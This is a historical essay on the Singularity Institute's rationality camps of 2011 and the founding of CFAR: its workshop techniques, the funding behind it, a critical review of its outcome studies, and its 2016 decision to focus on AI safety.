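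The eighteen-year-old had read many of the essays and watched many of the videos, but wrote that "the seriousness just never really hit my brain". He had not known that people were working on the problem. Nobody in the house could have missed this, because everyone they ate with was working on it. A later visitor said that writing a Less Wrong post felt worthwhile there because the other residents thought so too.

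People got answers faster through daily contact than in a comment thread, but they also had more reason to agree. Disagreeing is harder for a guest who depends on an organisation for a bed and most of his company than for someone reading its website. The Swedish developer said that fellows did not have to share the institute's beliefs and could argue about them as thoroughly as they liked. But he had just moved to another continent to be near the institute, so he was not a typical reader.

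Berkeley became the centre over about three years:

- 2009: The first fellows live in Santa Clara, about an hour's drive to the south.
- May to August 2011: The institute rents space in Berkeley for two training camps.
- 2012: CFAR opens in Berkeley.

The minicamps planned for 2012 were still scattered, with one weekend in Berkeley, another in the South Bay, and a full week at a retreat centre further east. People first came for free lodging, the chance of a software job, and company they could not find at home. One participant in 2011 had been to Less Wrong meetups in Chicago, St. Louis and the Bay Area, and found the camp far more fulfilling than any of them. He recalled that every conversation in the room was so interesting that he could hardly choose where to stand.

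### "Humans are not automatically strategic"

*Humans are not automatically strategic* (Salamon, 2010) explained what Salamon thought people needed to practise. A member called Lionhearted had asked why clever people waste so much effort, and had imagined someone who wants to be the best comedian ever and prepares by watching re-runs of *Garfield and Friends*. Salamon thought this needed no special psychological explanation, such as a fear of success. A randomly chosen eight-year-old will fail a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones. Most ways of pursuing a goal are likewise ineffective, and she thought neither evolution nor culture had pushed people hard enough towards the few that work.

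People do have goals in a weak sense, she wrote. They tell stories about them, choose activities that suit the part they see themselves playing, and sometimes feel glad or disappointed at the result. But they don't automatically do the following:

- ask what they are trying to achieve;
- ask how they could tell if they had achieved it, and how to track progress;
- become curious about information that would help;
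- gather it, for instance by finding out how other people reached the same goal;
- test many different methods, including unfamiliar ones, and record which work;
- put most of their remaining effort into the best ones;
- make sure that the goal is one they really want;
- arrange their surroundings and company so that they stay motivated.

Her examples are ordinary. People train for years "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries. They type with two fingers for hours every day and never try a typing course. They spend Saturdays enjoying themselves without noticing which of their habits they enjoy.

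The essay is important because Salamon distinguishes between seeing that these checks are useful and doing them. She guesses that perhaps 5% of people can see that they are useful once somebody points it out. Similarly, she knows that the glass floor of a tall building will hold her, but she is still afraid. She could train her fear by walking across the floor often enough, but people don't do that automatically either. Her belief about the floor is already correct, so she needs practice rather than more evidence or a better grasp of Bayes' theorem.

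The essay draws somewhat on ways of thinking about AI, though AI is not its subject. Salamon in effect asks whether people steer towards their goals as Yudkowsky's optimisation processes do, and concludes that they mostly don't. She says that humans are "only just on the cusp of general intelligence", and calls the pull of habit a "reward gradient", as a machine-learning researcher might.

The comparison with the calculus test is weaker than it seems, because the child has had no lessons, while adults can copy people who have succeeded, and lose money or customers when they choose badly. Scott Alexander had made a related point the year before, when he noticed that people with wild political opinions are often careful in business. Checking also takes time, and a person who ran through all eight questions before every decision would get little done. Salamon's examples avoid this problem because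 in each, a few hours of checking could bring benefits for years. She gave no evidence for the 5% and did not claim to know how well people can learn the checks. She ended by asking readers whether they had become more strategic, and how.

One of them was disappointed to find the others debating how intelligent humans are instead of suggesting solutions. He complained that talking about biases is fun but working on them is hard, and that Less Wrong was "UTTERLY LOSING" to ordinary self-help writers on time management. In May 2026 a Less Wrong member extended the essay's argument to people who try to improve their own emotional lives, in *Humans are not automatically strategic inner work edition*.

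### The minicamp of 2011

The institute held its first short course partly because the place it had rented in Berkeley for a ten-week summer programme happened to come with a free week at the start. Salamon used that week to run *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (Salamon, 2011), from 28 May to 4 June. She announced it only five weeks ahead, and 112 people applied for just over twenty places. The institute paid for everything except travel, though it also covered some participants' flights.

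Salamon planned to teach with Luke Muehlhauser, who often wrote on Less Wrong, and Divia Melwani. Of the sixteen three-hour sessions they planned, eight were on rationality, five on social skills such as body language and dress, and three on existential risk, including AI. The class would split into two groups for AI risk and Bayesian probability, based on how much people already knew.

A popular exercise taught participants to calculate the value of information, which is how much better they can expect to choose if they find something out first. Salamon's example of comparing salaries shows how it works. Suppose someone is about to train for one job and thinks there is a 20% chance that another, equally pleasant, pays $5,000 a year more. If they would stay in it for ten years, looking up the salaries is worth about

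0.2 × $5,000 × 10 = $10,000

which is a good return on an afternoon's work. Participants practised asking how large a benefit is, how long it lasts and how often it recurs, so the exercise was also a remedy for scope neglect.

Salamon published the results of an anonymous exit survey the following spring in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (Salamon, 2012). Participants had answered each question on a scale from 0 to 10:

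| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are you glad you came? | 10 | 9.3 |
| Did you like spending time with the other participants? | 9 | 8.8 |
| Are you more motivated to modify your emotions and dispositions? | 9 | 8.3 |
| Are you more motivated to learn epistemic rationality? | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Have you gained social skills? | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Will your life go significantly differently? | 7.5 | 6.9 |
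| Has your epistemic rationality improved? | 7 | 6.9 |
| Have you become more skilled at modifying your emotions? | 7 | 6.3 |

Participants gave the highest scores to enjoyment, followed by motivation, and the lowest mostly to the skills they had come to learn. Even the lowest scores were respectable, but all the scores were opinions given at the end of an exciting week among new friends. Nobody had tested the participants before and after, or compared them with applicants who did not get in. The organisers had asked for accuracy rather than praise, which may have made the ratings slightly more accurate.

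Readers quickly saw the weakness of this evidence. One wrote that ratings from 0 to 10 are useless because the median is around 7 for almost anything. Yudkowsky replied that the organisers had noticed something similar at their weekly sessions, where feedback scores hardly changed however much people seemed to enjoy themselves. A former trainer said that such forms had mainly served to keep his boss happy, and that testing what people had learned was most useful. Another reader asked what evidence the minicamp could offer that a Christian retreat couldn't offer just as easily. Yudkowsky answered that its participants could explain the mathematics behind what they did. That is a real difference in content, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions afterwards.

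The most detailed evidence comes from a man who worked for the games company Valve and wrote about the camp almost a year later. He had practised the guitar for 415 hours, using techniques from the camp to make himself enjoy it, and had deliberately changed his feelings about having children. At work he had helped introduce meetings where people made predictions before launching a new feature. His account is more convincing than a score because it describes things he did. But he had only just taken up the guitar when he went to the camp, and people who write long reports are likely to be those who gained most.

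His account also suggests that a camp could win support for the institute without asking for it. He recalled that very few participants were strongly committed to reducing existential risk, that several had come because of the Harry Potter novel, and that many were sceptical. He heard no appeals for money and thought the teachers had said almost too little about AI. He had arrived suspecting that the institute was somewhat like a religion, but left thinking much better of it and of the people who ran it.

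### The boot camp

The longer programme was more ambitious and went less well. Jasen Murray, who ran it, announced in *Rationality Boot Camp* (Murray, 2011) that participants would spend ten weeks, six days a week, learning mental skills. They would meditate every day, learn to draw to notice more, and practise "Rejection Therapy", making requests that other people would almost certainly refuse. Some would finish at the Burning Man festival in the Nevada desert. Murray also promised to run experiments on the participants to find out which exercises worked best.

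A reader who wanted the programme to succeed calculated that army recruits train for about eleven hours a day, or 660 hours over the length of the programme. A standard college course has 42 hours of classes. He could see how to fill that time with press-ups but not with lessons in thinking, and advised starting with one week. Others could not give up a summer's wages, or wanted to know if they could refuse an exercise. The institute did try a short course first, the free week in Berkeley, but it ended only days before the long one began.

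John Faben, who took part, described the opening classes in *The first four days* (Faben, 2011). He lived in a house with ten other people and enjoyed it, but doubted the curriculum. For Rejection Therapy he asked strangers to swap T-shirts with him and went into at least three shops to ask for free ice cream. Others asked people in the street for money, and he did not want to become someone who does that. He had to stare into another person's eyes for fifteen minutes, and Muehlhauser could not convince him that this was useful. (Muehlhauser later said it helps people to hold eye contact when they need to, for example with someone of high status.)

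Salamon's own classes used trivia questions that hardly anyone could answer. In one game, everybody guessed privately, shared their guesses and reasons, and then guessed again. This is a rough version of the exchange in Aumann's agreement theorem. Faben noticed that he adjusted his guesses too little towards the others', but added, "We didn't keep proper records". In another game, pairs defended their guesses in a heated argument to learn to recognise the feeling of inventing reasons. Faben and his partner could not do it, because neither could pretend to care about something they could look up in seconds. He got more out of an exercise in which people gave the real causes of a belief instead of justifying it.

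Salamon thanked him in the comments and explained that the arguing game was also meant to let people practise changing their minds. She suggested that he try the exercises wholeheartedly first and judge them separately, because it is hard to learn while wondering whether the course is silly. She wrote that rationality is in some ways easier to learn than to teach, and that if the camp worked, it would be because participants actively shaped it. This is sensible advice to a student but a risky way to judge a course, since a teacher can then blame any failure on the students' attitude. Salamon did ask for criticism, and said the organisers were running the camp mostly to learn how to run such programmes.

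The promised experiments could not have shown much. With eleven people in groups of five and six, the averages of the two groups would have to differ by about

2.26 × √(1/5 + 1/6) ≈ 1.4

standard deviations to pass the usual test of statistical significance. That is equivalent to about 20 points on an IQ test, and few lessons have so large an effect. Trying each exercise on everyone and comparing people with themselves would have worked better, but only if somebody kept records.

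By spring 2012, Yudkowsky was describing the boot camp as less successful than the minicamp. He said the organisers knew why but did not want to explain in public, because the reason involved particular managers who had done worse than others. One participant suggested other reasons: people who could spare a whole summer were younger and had less going on in their lives, and the crowded house became unpleasant after a few weeks. A reader replied that this might explain why they enjoyed it less, but not why they would learn less, since they had many more hours of teaching. He suspected that the organisers were measuring success by how much people liked a camp. Nobody had yet followed up the minicamp's participants systematically, so the organisers had little other evidence when they decided to repeat the shorter format.

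### A separate organisation for teaching

Rice and Naik date the founding papers of what became CFAR to 18 July 2011, when the boot camp was still running. The organisers had therefore begun to separate teaching from the institute before they could know how the camp would turn out. Their reasons probably had more to do with the institute's purpose and the cost of teaching than with the camp's results. The new nonprofit was legally called the Feynman Foundation until July 2012.

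When Salamon announced the minicamp, she had said openly that the institute was paying for it to reduce existential risk, and that it needed rational, effective people who could do research, fund it or use their influence. A donor asked whether there was a plan for how graduates would do this. One reader suggested that people who benefited would be much more likely to donate for the rest of their lives, and another was uncomfortable with holding a camp to raise donations. One applicant wanted advice on describing the camp to his parents without making it sound like a cult. As long as the institute was the host, even someone who came only to learn about probability had reason to wonder what it wanted from them.

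For the 2012 minicamps, Salamon dropped "Existential Risk" from the title and the three sessions from the programme. Participants could still discuss the subject in individual meetings, "optionally for those interested". Many of Yudkowsky's readers had never been interested in AI, and a separate organisation could more credibly offer them a course that made the subject optional than an institute devoted to AI could. The change did not settle whether the teaching was ultimately for the sake of AI safety, a question Salamon answered more directly in 2016.

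Teaching had also become a full-time job. Salamon estimated that about five people worked for more than a month to prepare each camp, most of them for $3,000 a month, for a total of at least roughly $15,000. The institute now charged $650 for a long weekend, but about $460 of that went to four nights' food and lodging. With 25 participants, the remaining $190 or so each would total about $4,750, less than a third of the staff cost. The camps needed donors as well as fees, and some people who would pay to improve human reasoning did not want to pay for research on superintelligence. Salamon was also looking for teachers and curriculum designers, who would not need the mathematics that the institute wanted in its researchers, and she hoped to find some among the camps' participants.

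## 2012 to 2016: What CFAR's workshops taught and what was measured

Salamon and her colleagues called their new organisation the "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org" until May 2012. The Singularity Institute then announced the name CFAR in a monthly progress report, according to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. By the end of August the founders had held three more minicamps and a first summer programme for high school students. Salamon, Critch and Smith had trained as mathematicians, and Galef was best known for a podcast. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Keith Stanovich, who had spent their careers studying errors of judgement, served as advisers.

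The workshops made money, but not enough to pay for everything else. In late 2013 CFAR was spending about $40,000 a month on its office and staff, and its five full-time employees each earned $3,500 a month before tax. With seven workshops that year, each would have had to bring in nearly $69,000 beyond its own food and lodging to cover those costs. A class of 25 people paying the full price of about $4,000 would bring in $100,000, but some people paid less. In *Why CFAR?* (Salamon, 2013), CFAR asked donors to make up the difference and promised that supporters would match gifts of up to $150,000.

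### What CFAR said about AI

CFAR's workshop invitations hardly mentioned AI. *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)* asked for entrepreneurs, students, teachers, scientists, engineers and activists, or anyone else who was "analytical, friendly, and motivated" to improve their career, personal life or society.

Salamon told donors more about CFAR's purpose. She said it wanted to create people who would solve important problems, "whatever the important problems turn out to be", and that such people needed competence, accurate beliefs and a wish to do good. When explaining the summer programme, she said that if AI turned out to be dangerous, there was a good chance that at least one important figure in its development would have had outstanding mathematics results at school, and that CFAR might be able to reach that person early.

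The connection was plainer in the comments. One reader called CFAR the "ultimate hedge" for MIRI, because if MIRI's mission was misguided, CFAR would have trained the people who noticed. Yudkowsky preferred to say that if MIRI's work failed, or succeeded but wasn't enough, CFAR might provide "a fully generic bonus on paths unseen in advance". Salamon wrote that CFAR also attracted people who were interested in business or in their own abilities and had not yet thought seriously about doing good, but who might after coming to CFAR.

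Some of the money came from people who also funded AI research. One donor in the thread gave CFAR $40,000 and had earlier reported giving MIRI $130,000 in a single year. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also supported MIRI, paid for Estonian students to attend workshops.

These statements are consistent. Training that helps with any important problem is also useful to someone who thinks the most important one is AI, and the founders discussed this openly on Less Wrong. But someone who read only the invitation could not have known that some of the organisation's backers saw it as a reserve for MIRI. In *Why CFAR's Mission?* (January 2016), Salamon wrote that CFAR most wanted to train the people most likely to have a useful effect on the world. This was a narrower group than everyone who wanted a better career, but she still named no particular problem.

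### Four days at a workshop

About a week before the workshop, a participant filled in a survey about their happiness, work and habits. They then spent four days living with the instructors and about 25 to 35 other participants, mostly in their twenties. CFAR gave discounts to some people, particularly those trying to do good, and offered a refund to anyone who decided afterwards that the workshop had not been worth the money.

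Participants began by listing things in their lives that were not going well, which the instructors called "bugs". A bug could be as small as a habit of losing keys. Instructors taught short classes to small groups, and people practised each technique on their own bugs, often with a partner. In one exercise they set a timer for five minutes and tried to solve a problem before it rang. Participants also used prediction markets to bet on events during the workshop, but many of the classes dealt with habits, motivation and planning. Salamon had complained in 2010 that people do not automatically check whether their methods serve their goals, and the classes gave participants practice in doing so.

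The curriculum changed quickly. One participant, whose account CFAR published, attended in May 2012 and again a year later, and thought the second workshop was about ten times as good. Jennifer Kahn, who attended a later workshop for *The New York Times Magazine*, found some techniques useful for changing her habits but disliked the groupthink, the jargon and the lack of privacy.

After going home, participants could keep in touch through an alumni mailing list, parties and reunions. About a year later, CFAR asked them to fill in the survey again.

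### Trigger-action plans

A trigger-action plan links a small action to an event that a person is sure to notice. Suppose a man keeps forgetting to take his blood pressure tablet. If he resolves to take it every morning, he still has to remember at the right moment, which is exactly what he is bad at. Instead, he can:

1. choose a trigger that already occurs every morning, such as the click of the kettle when it boils;
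2. choose an action that takes a few seconds, such as picking up the packet of tablets beside the kettle;
3. put them together in one sentence: "When the kettle clicks, I pick up the packet";
4. imagine hearing the click and reaching for the packet, several times over;
5. try it for a few days, and choose another trigger if he fails to notice this one.

This technique has the best evidence of the four. Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions, and Peter Gollwitzer had been studying them since the 1990s. In 2006 he and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that people who made these plans did an average of 0.65 standard deviations better at reaching their goals. A 2024 review of 642 tests found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome.

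Effects on everyday behaviour can be smaller. Katherine Milkman and colleagues asked some employees to write down the date and time when they would get a flu vaccination. About 37% of them got one, compared with 33% of those who received only the ordinary reminder. Mariana Carrera and colleagues tried a similar prompt with gym members and found no effect on how often they went. A one-sentence plan is therefore more likely to help someone take his tablets than to keep him exercising for a year.

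### Goal factoring

Goal factoring is for activities that people keep up for several reasons, some of which they may not have noticed. For example, a woman might cook a large dinner for her family every Sunday and have come to dread it. She would list everything she gets from the dinner: she sees her brother, the children learn to cook, and her mother is pleased. She would also list the drawbacks, mainly that it takes the whole afternoon.

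Next, she imagines getting everything on the list without the dinner. If she feels relieved, the list is probably complete. If she feels reluctant, she looks for what she has left out, and may realise that Sunday dinner is the only time in the week when nobody looks at a phone. Then she looks for an easier way to achieve each aim. The children could cook on Wednesdays, and her brother could have everyone to lunch with the phones in a drawer. Or she might keep the dinner and dread it less because she knows what it is for.

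CFAR developed this exercise itself, and there is little sign that anyone has tested it as a whole. Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney tested something close to its middle step, and reported in 2008 that people who listed their aims for an important decision left out nearly half of those they later recognised as relevant. This is a good reason to search for missing aims, but it doesn't show that people who find them make better choices.

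### Imagining that a plan has failed

CFAR called this technique "murphyjitsu", after jiu-jitsu and Murphy's law that whatever can go wrong will. Suppose a couple flying abroad in August plan to renew their passports in June. They imagine that it is the morning of the flight and the passports have not come, and ask themselves how surprised they are. If they are not very surprised, they ask what probably happened. Perhaps they never had their photographs taken, because the shop closes before they get home from work. They decide to go on Saturday morning, then imagine the failure again and look for the next most likely cause, repeating this until failure would really surprise them.

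People do need this kind of help. In a study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took about 55. The psychologist Gary Klein had recommended a similar exercise to companies under the name "premortem". He relied on experiments by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues, who found in 1989 that people think of more reasons for an event if they treat it as certain to have happened. The additional reasons are not necessarily good ones, however. Beth Veinott, Klein and a colleague later found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than listing its advantages and disadvantages did. People are usually overconfident, so this was probably an improvement, but nobody carried out the plan to see if the reasons were right.

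This technique is the closest of the four to Yudkowsky's rule that an AI designer must not be content with "I don't see why this would fail". It works less well for designing AI because it relies on a person's sense of what would be surprising, and nobody has the experience with superintelligence that the couple have with closed shops and late post.

### Double crux

Double crux is a way for two people to find out what their disagreement depends on. Suppose Ana thinks her father should stop driving and her sister Beth thinks he should continue. Each asks herself what would change her mind. Ana would let him continue if she believed he could see well at night, and Beth would want him to stop if she believed he couldn't. His night vision is then a crux for both of them, and they can send him to an optician instead of arguing about his independence.

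Finding such a belief usually takes longer. Beth might first say that giving up the car would make him lonely. But if Ana would want him to stop even then, loneliness is not a crux for her, and they have to keep looking. When they find a shared crux they can't check, they treat it as a new disagreement and look for the cruxes behind it.

CFAR took up double crux later than the other three techniques. In December 2016 Salamon wrote that Galef would start a small project to hold double crux conversations with people in technology companies and universities. No experiments had tested the technique itself, but scientists had tried something similar. In 2001 Barbara Mellers arbitrated a dispute between Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman over the Linda problem. Hertwig and Kahneman agreed on experiments in advance and learned something from the results, but still disagreed about what the results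 meant.

The closest test on AI was a project that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent weeks looking for the questions that divided them. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%, both close to where they had started. The two groups understood each other's views better, but much of their disagreement was about long-run expectations that no event in the next few years could settle. Hanson and Yudkowsky had run into the same difficulty in 2008.

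### The randomised trial of 2012

CFAR first measured its results with a randomized trial, the strongest kind of study. For its first minicamps in 2012, it chose at random which of a group of suitable applicants to admit. Fifteen were admitted and 17 served as controls, though *Vice* later gave the total as 50. Salamon told donors that a year later there was no visible rise in income, happiness or exercise. Dan Keys reports in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that the trial did find increases in emotional stability and in general self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their ability to deal with problems.

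The trial was too small to show much either way. By the same calculation as for the 2011 boot camp, the averages of the two groups had to differ by about 0.72 standard deviations to count as significant. If the workshop raised happiness by 0.2 standard deviations, a trial of this size would have detected the effect less than one time in ten. CFAR had also asked many questions, so some differences were likely to look significant by chance. Salamon said the staff had known this and wanted to find out which questions were worth studying more carefully.

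The trial also included interviews on intellectual topics, which CFAR used to try to score how well people reasoned. The interviews were the part of the trial most closely related to the original argument about AI risk. But the scores were unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so CFAR did not repeat the interviews a year later.

Keys did not publish the full results at the time because he thought they were not very informative, and he later called that decision a mistake. Meanwhile, CFAR claimed on its website that it was "breaking new ground" by using randomised trials to study how rationality training affects people's lives. When a critic on Less Wrong pointed out that CFAR had published no papers on these trials, it admitted it should not be making the claim.

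### The follow-up of 2015

CFAR's next study had more people but no control group. Keys, a research associate there, compared people's answers about themselves shortly before a workshop with their answers roughly a year later. Of the 196 people who answered the first survey before a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015, 135 answered the second. He chose this design because a randomised trial would have meant making people wait a year when they wanted to come.

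Keys measured each change in standard deviations of the first survey's answers. An increase of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

| Measure | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
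| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Correct answer to a logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| General self-efficacy | 0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social life | 0.11 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Thirteen of the 24 results in Keys's summary were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. So participants did describe themselves differently a year later. It is much harder to say whether the workshop caused this, or whether their lives had changed as much as their descriptions.

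Keys trusts the two largest changes less than the others. CFAR taught people that they should plan for obstacles and that emotions can be useful, so after the workshop they knew which answers sounded good. Keys had also sent surveys to two friends of each participant. Their replies would have helped with this problem, but he had not finished collecting them when he wrote.

People who got nothing from the workshop may have been less willing to answer the second survey. If the 61 people who didn't reply had not changed at all, the largest effect would fall from 0.45 to about 0.31. Keys thought this assumption was too pessimistic. For the last two workshops, he kept following up until 88% of people had replied, and the overall effect was no smaller than in the full sample. Missing replies therefore probably explain only a little of the improvement.

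The lack of a control group matters more. Participants were 27 on average, an age at which people often change jobs or find partners. The share in a relationship rose from 58% to 67% over the year, which seems to explain the whole rise in satisfaction with their love lives. Some participants would surely have found a partner without a workshop.

Keys answers that happiness and emotional stability do not normally rise during people's twenties, and that conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year. He also found that people who took the second survey after a longer gap had not improved more than those who took it sooner. This is good evidence against steady improvement over time. It does not rule out a single change at about the time of the workshop that would have happened anyway, because people who pay $4,000 to learn how to change their lives may already have decided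 to do so.

People may also have signed up during a bad period and then recovered, as most people do. Keys asked his colleagues whether participants tended to arrive at a low or a high point. Five replied, all saying they were guessing, and their answers averaged 0.4 on a scale from −10 (low) to 10 (high). One reader of the study suggested comparing participants with people who had wanted to attend but had schedule conflicts. Keys had considered other comparison groups, such as Less Wrong readers, but decided against them. Someone else had proposed comparing the workshop with a motivational seminar disguised as a CFAR workshop, which would have shown whether the content mattered.

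The study provides almost no evidence about whether participants reasoned better. Keys tested calibration, anchoring and the effect of how a question is worded, but participants as a group showed no significant bias on these tests, so the workshop had no measured bias to reduce. Keys also used a logic puzzle, which participants found harder. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But if she is, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her, so the answer is yes either way. Before the workshop, 34% of those asked got it right, compared with 43% of a different group asked afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

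Keys writes that the study did not focus on the accuracy of people's beliefs or their effect on the world. Yudkowsky's 2006 argument depended on training making people's beliefs more accurate on a subject where they get no feedback. CFAR had useful evidence that its alumni felt better and more effective, but that evidence did not test Yudkowsky's argument.

### Counting alumni with more impact

In May 2016 CFAR tried to measure its effects on the world more directly. It asked alumni about their work, and its staff read the answers and counted people whose current path seemed high-impact and substantially better than their old one, provided CFAR had played a significant part in the change. By this standard, 18% of those surveyed had an "increase in expected impact".

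As *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* points out, the measure's weakness is that it depends on people constructing a story in hindsight about what changed them. It also depends on what the staff considered a high-impact path. Judges who thought AI dangerous would be more likely than other judges to count someone who left a bank to work on AI safety.

In reply, Keys defended the use of several imperfect measures. He regarded standard personality tests mainly as a check that workshops did something. The results arrived months later, were too noisy to compare one workshop with the next, and could not show whether a new version of a class was better than the old one. His view was reasonable for someone who had to revise a class within a month. But it left CFAR to improve its curriculum largely by the staff's impressions of how a class had gone, and the 2011 camps had already shown that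 people can enjoy a session without learning much from it.

Salamon later gave a similar explanation for why CFAR failed to develop a really effective art of rationality. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, she thought it was easier, and more rewarding in the short run, to imitate teaching rationality than to develop and test techniques that work. Students could give the answers they thought their teachers wanted, and both would feel that something had happened.

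### What other researchers found

Researchers with no connection to CFAR have had somewhat more success in showing that training can reduce bias. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that people showed less of several biases after one session with a computer game in which they made biased choices and then received explanations of their mistakes. The game worked better than a video, and part of the benefit remained at least two months later. Unlike a warning, such a game gives people practice and feedback, as the early experiments on overconfidence did.

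Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge then tested whether the effect carried over to a more realistic decision. They had business students play the game either before or after a course exercise about whether to enter a car in a race despite a history of engine failures. Nothing in the exercise reminded the students of the training. Those who had already played were 29% less likely to choose the worse option, a choice that relied on considering only evidence that fitted a favoured theory.

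The most relevant results on forecasting come from a tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Welton Chang and colleagues reported that less than an hour of training in probability and common biases made volunteers' forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than those of an untrained group. The organisers assigned people to training at random, and the advantage appeared in all four years. They measured accuracy by how far each forecast probability was from what happened, rather than by whether people felt more rational.

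Reviews of the whole field are more cautious. In 2021 Hans Korteling and colleagues found only about a dozen adequate studies of whether training lasts, and just one of whether it carries over to a different kind of task. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that training improves real-life decisions. In 2025 Swaryandini and colleagues combined 54 randomised trials covering nearly 11,000 students, and found that teaching reduced bias by about 0.26 standard deviations on average.

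Training modestly improves forecasting, and helps most when people practise and learn how they did. The tournament's questions about elections and wars usually had answers within a year, so forecasters could see their mistakes. Nobody yet knows whether the same training makes anyone better at estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there are no scores for those estimates.

### Was it mainly a way to meet people?

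One longtime reader of the blogs, who moved to the Bay Area in 2014, remembers CFAR alumni routinely saying that the main benefit was socialising with one another. A commenter on Salamon's 2013 appeal had worried that if CFAR failed to make people effective and rational, it might survive as something like a fraternity, where membership is useful because members help each other. He thought that by charging fees in advance, CFAR could prosper in that form without achieving its purpose.

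CFAR intended the friendships. Salamon had told donors that it aimed to build a community and that "linking people together" was part of the plan. She expected a network of people with different backgrounds to think better than any single unbiased person. Keys likewise counted a friendship or a useful conversation at a workshop among the ways the workshop might have changed someone's life, so his results would include the value of the network.

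His figures support the criticism less than one might expect. After a year, alumni were not significantly more satisfied with their social lives and did not report significantly more people they could confide in or stay with. They also did not have more conversations about how to become effective. The improvements were mostly in work and mood. But one new acquaintance who offers someone a job can matter more than ten friends, and counting friends does not measure this. If the network was the main benefit, CFAR could have provided it with a cheaper course or without a course at all.

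### Programmes for students and AI researchers

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) was free for high school students who were exceptionally good at mathematics. It lasted eight days at Berkeley in August 2012 and about two weeks in later years. According to *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt organised the second program with CFAR. Both were doctoral students who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and both later became well known for research on AI safety. Critch was one of the instructors.

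The teaching was informal. Future of Life Institute's *Teaching Today's AI Students to Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (2018) describes a talk by an engineer on mistakes that mathematical people make later in life. The organisers thought that conversations after class often mattered more than the classes, so they set aside time for these conversations. In 2017 they made half of the classes optional, and the students still filled them.

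Salamon thought SPARC especially important because its students might influence future technology. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to effective altruism, gave it $304,000 in 2016 and renewed its support two years later, partly in the hope that students would learn about effective altruism and the issues its supporters care about. The programme continued after its connection with CFAR's early workshops ended, and Open Philanthropy's *SPARC* (2024) records another $180,000 from a budget for reducing global catastrophic risks. Students need not have come because of AI, since a seventeen-year-old who likes mathematics has other good reasons to spend two free weeks with people who share that interest.

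CFAR was more direct with adults. In July 2015 it ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a course of almost three weeks for people who might work on MIRI's research. The same month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, recommended CFAR for a grant of $111,757 to hold a workshop for 45 of "the most promising AI students". That was about $2,500 per student, well below the price of an ordinary workshop. Rice and Naik could not establish whether the grant was for the Summer Fellows Program or a different programme.

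The fellows programme aimed to recruit staff for MIRI, and an outsider could check whether MIRI hired people from it. When Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 for general support in July 2016, it said that it had doubts about CFAR's management and had seen only limited improvements over the previous two years. The possible exception was the fellows programme, which it understood had been relatively successful at recruiting for MIRI. CFAR's *Metrics and Milestones* promised that within six months the organisation would be able to say quickly how much money it had raised and spent. It also promised clear measures of how well CFAR was "pointing competent people at important problems" and how much it improved their skills.

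## 2016 to 2026: The dispute over whether CFAR should serve AI safety

CFAR was vague about AI until 3 December 2016. In *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) wrote that the organisation cared a lot about AI safety and would aim its teaching at the relatively small groups of people trying to reduce existential risk.

### Salamon's reasons

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, and Salamon noted that everyone from *The Economist* to President Obama was now discussing AI risk. She thought the way supporters of AI safety work reasoned, both alone and together, was a bigger problem than a shortage of supporters. People who have adopted the opinion that AI is dangerous without learning the reasons for it can't do much to make AI safer.

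She wanted to teach AI researchers who already cared about safety, effective altruists choosing a career, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking can work on a subject this confusing. She suspected that teaching these people would improve humanity's chances the most for each dollar CFAR spent. She argued to everyone else that being killed by a scientist or policymaker who reasons badly would be worse than reasoning badly themselves.

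She promised that CFAR would not try to spread its own views on AI. Making AI safe was a research problem, she argued, and nobody yet had opinions that others could simply copy and succeed. She called the usual kind of outreach "signal boosting" and CFAR's approach "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, which measures how accurate someone's predictions are.

Jonah Sinick pointed out in the comments that a low Brier score is the good kind, so nobody should want to boost it. He also had a more serious complaint. Suppose an event happens that one forecaster had given a chance of 1% and another a chance of one in a million. Their scores are

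(1 − 0.01)² ≈ 0.98 and (1 − 0.000001)² ≈ 1.00

which are nearly the same, although the second forecaster was far more wrong. The logarithmic score that Yudkowsky favours gives them −2 and −6. This matters for AI, since some people call a catastrophe unlikely and others call it practically impossible. But neither rule could tell CFAR if it was succeeding, since nobody can yet score predictions about superintelligence.

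### What would stay the same, and how readers took the news

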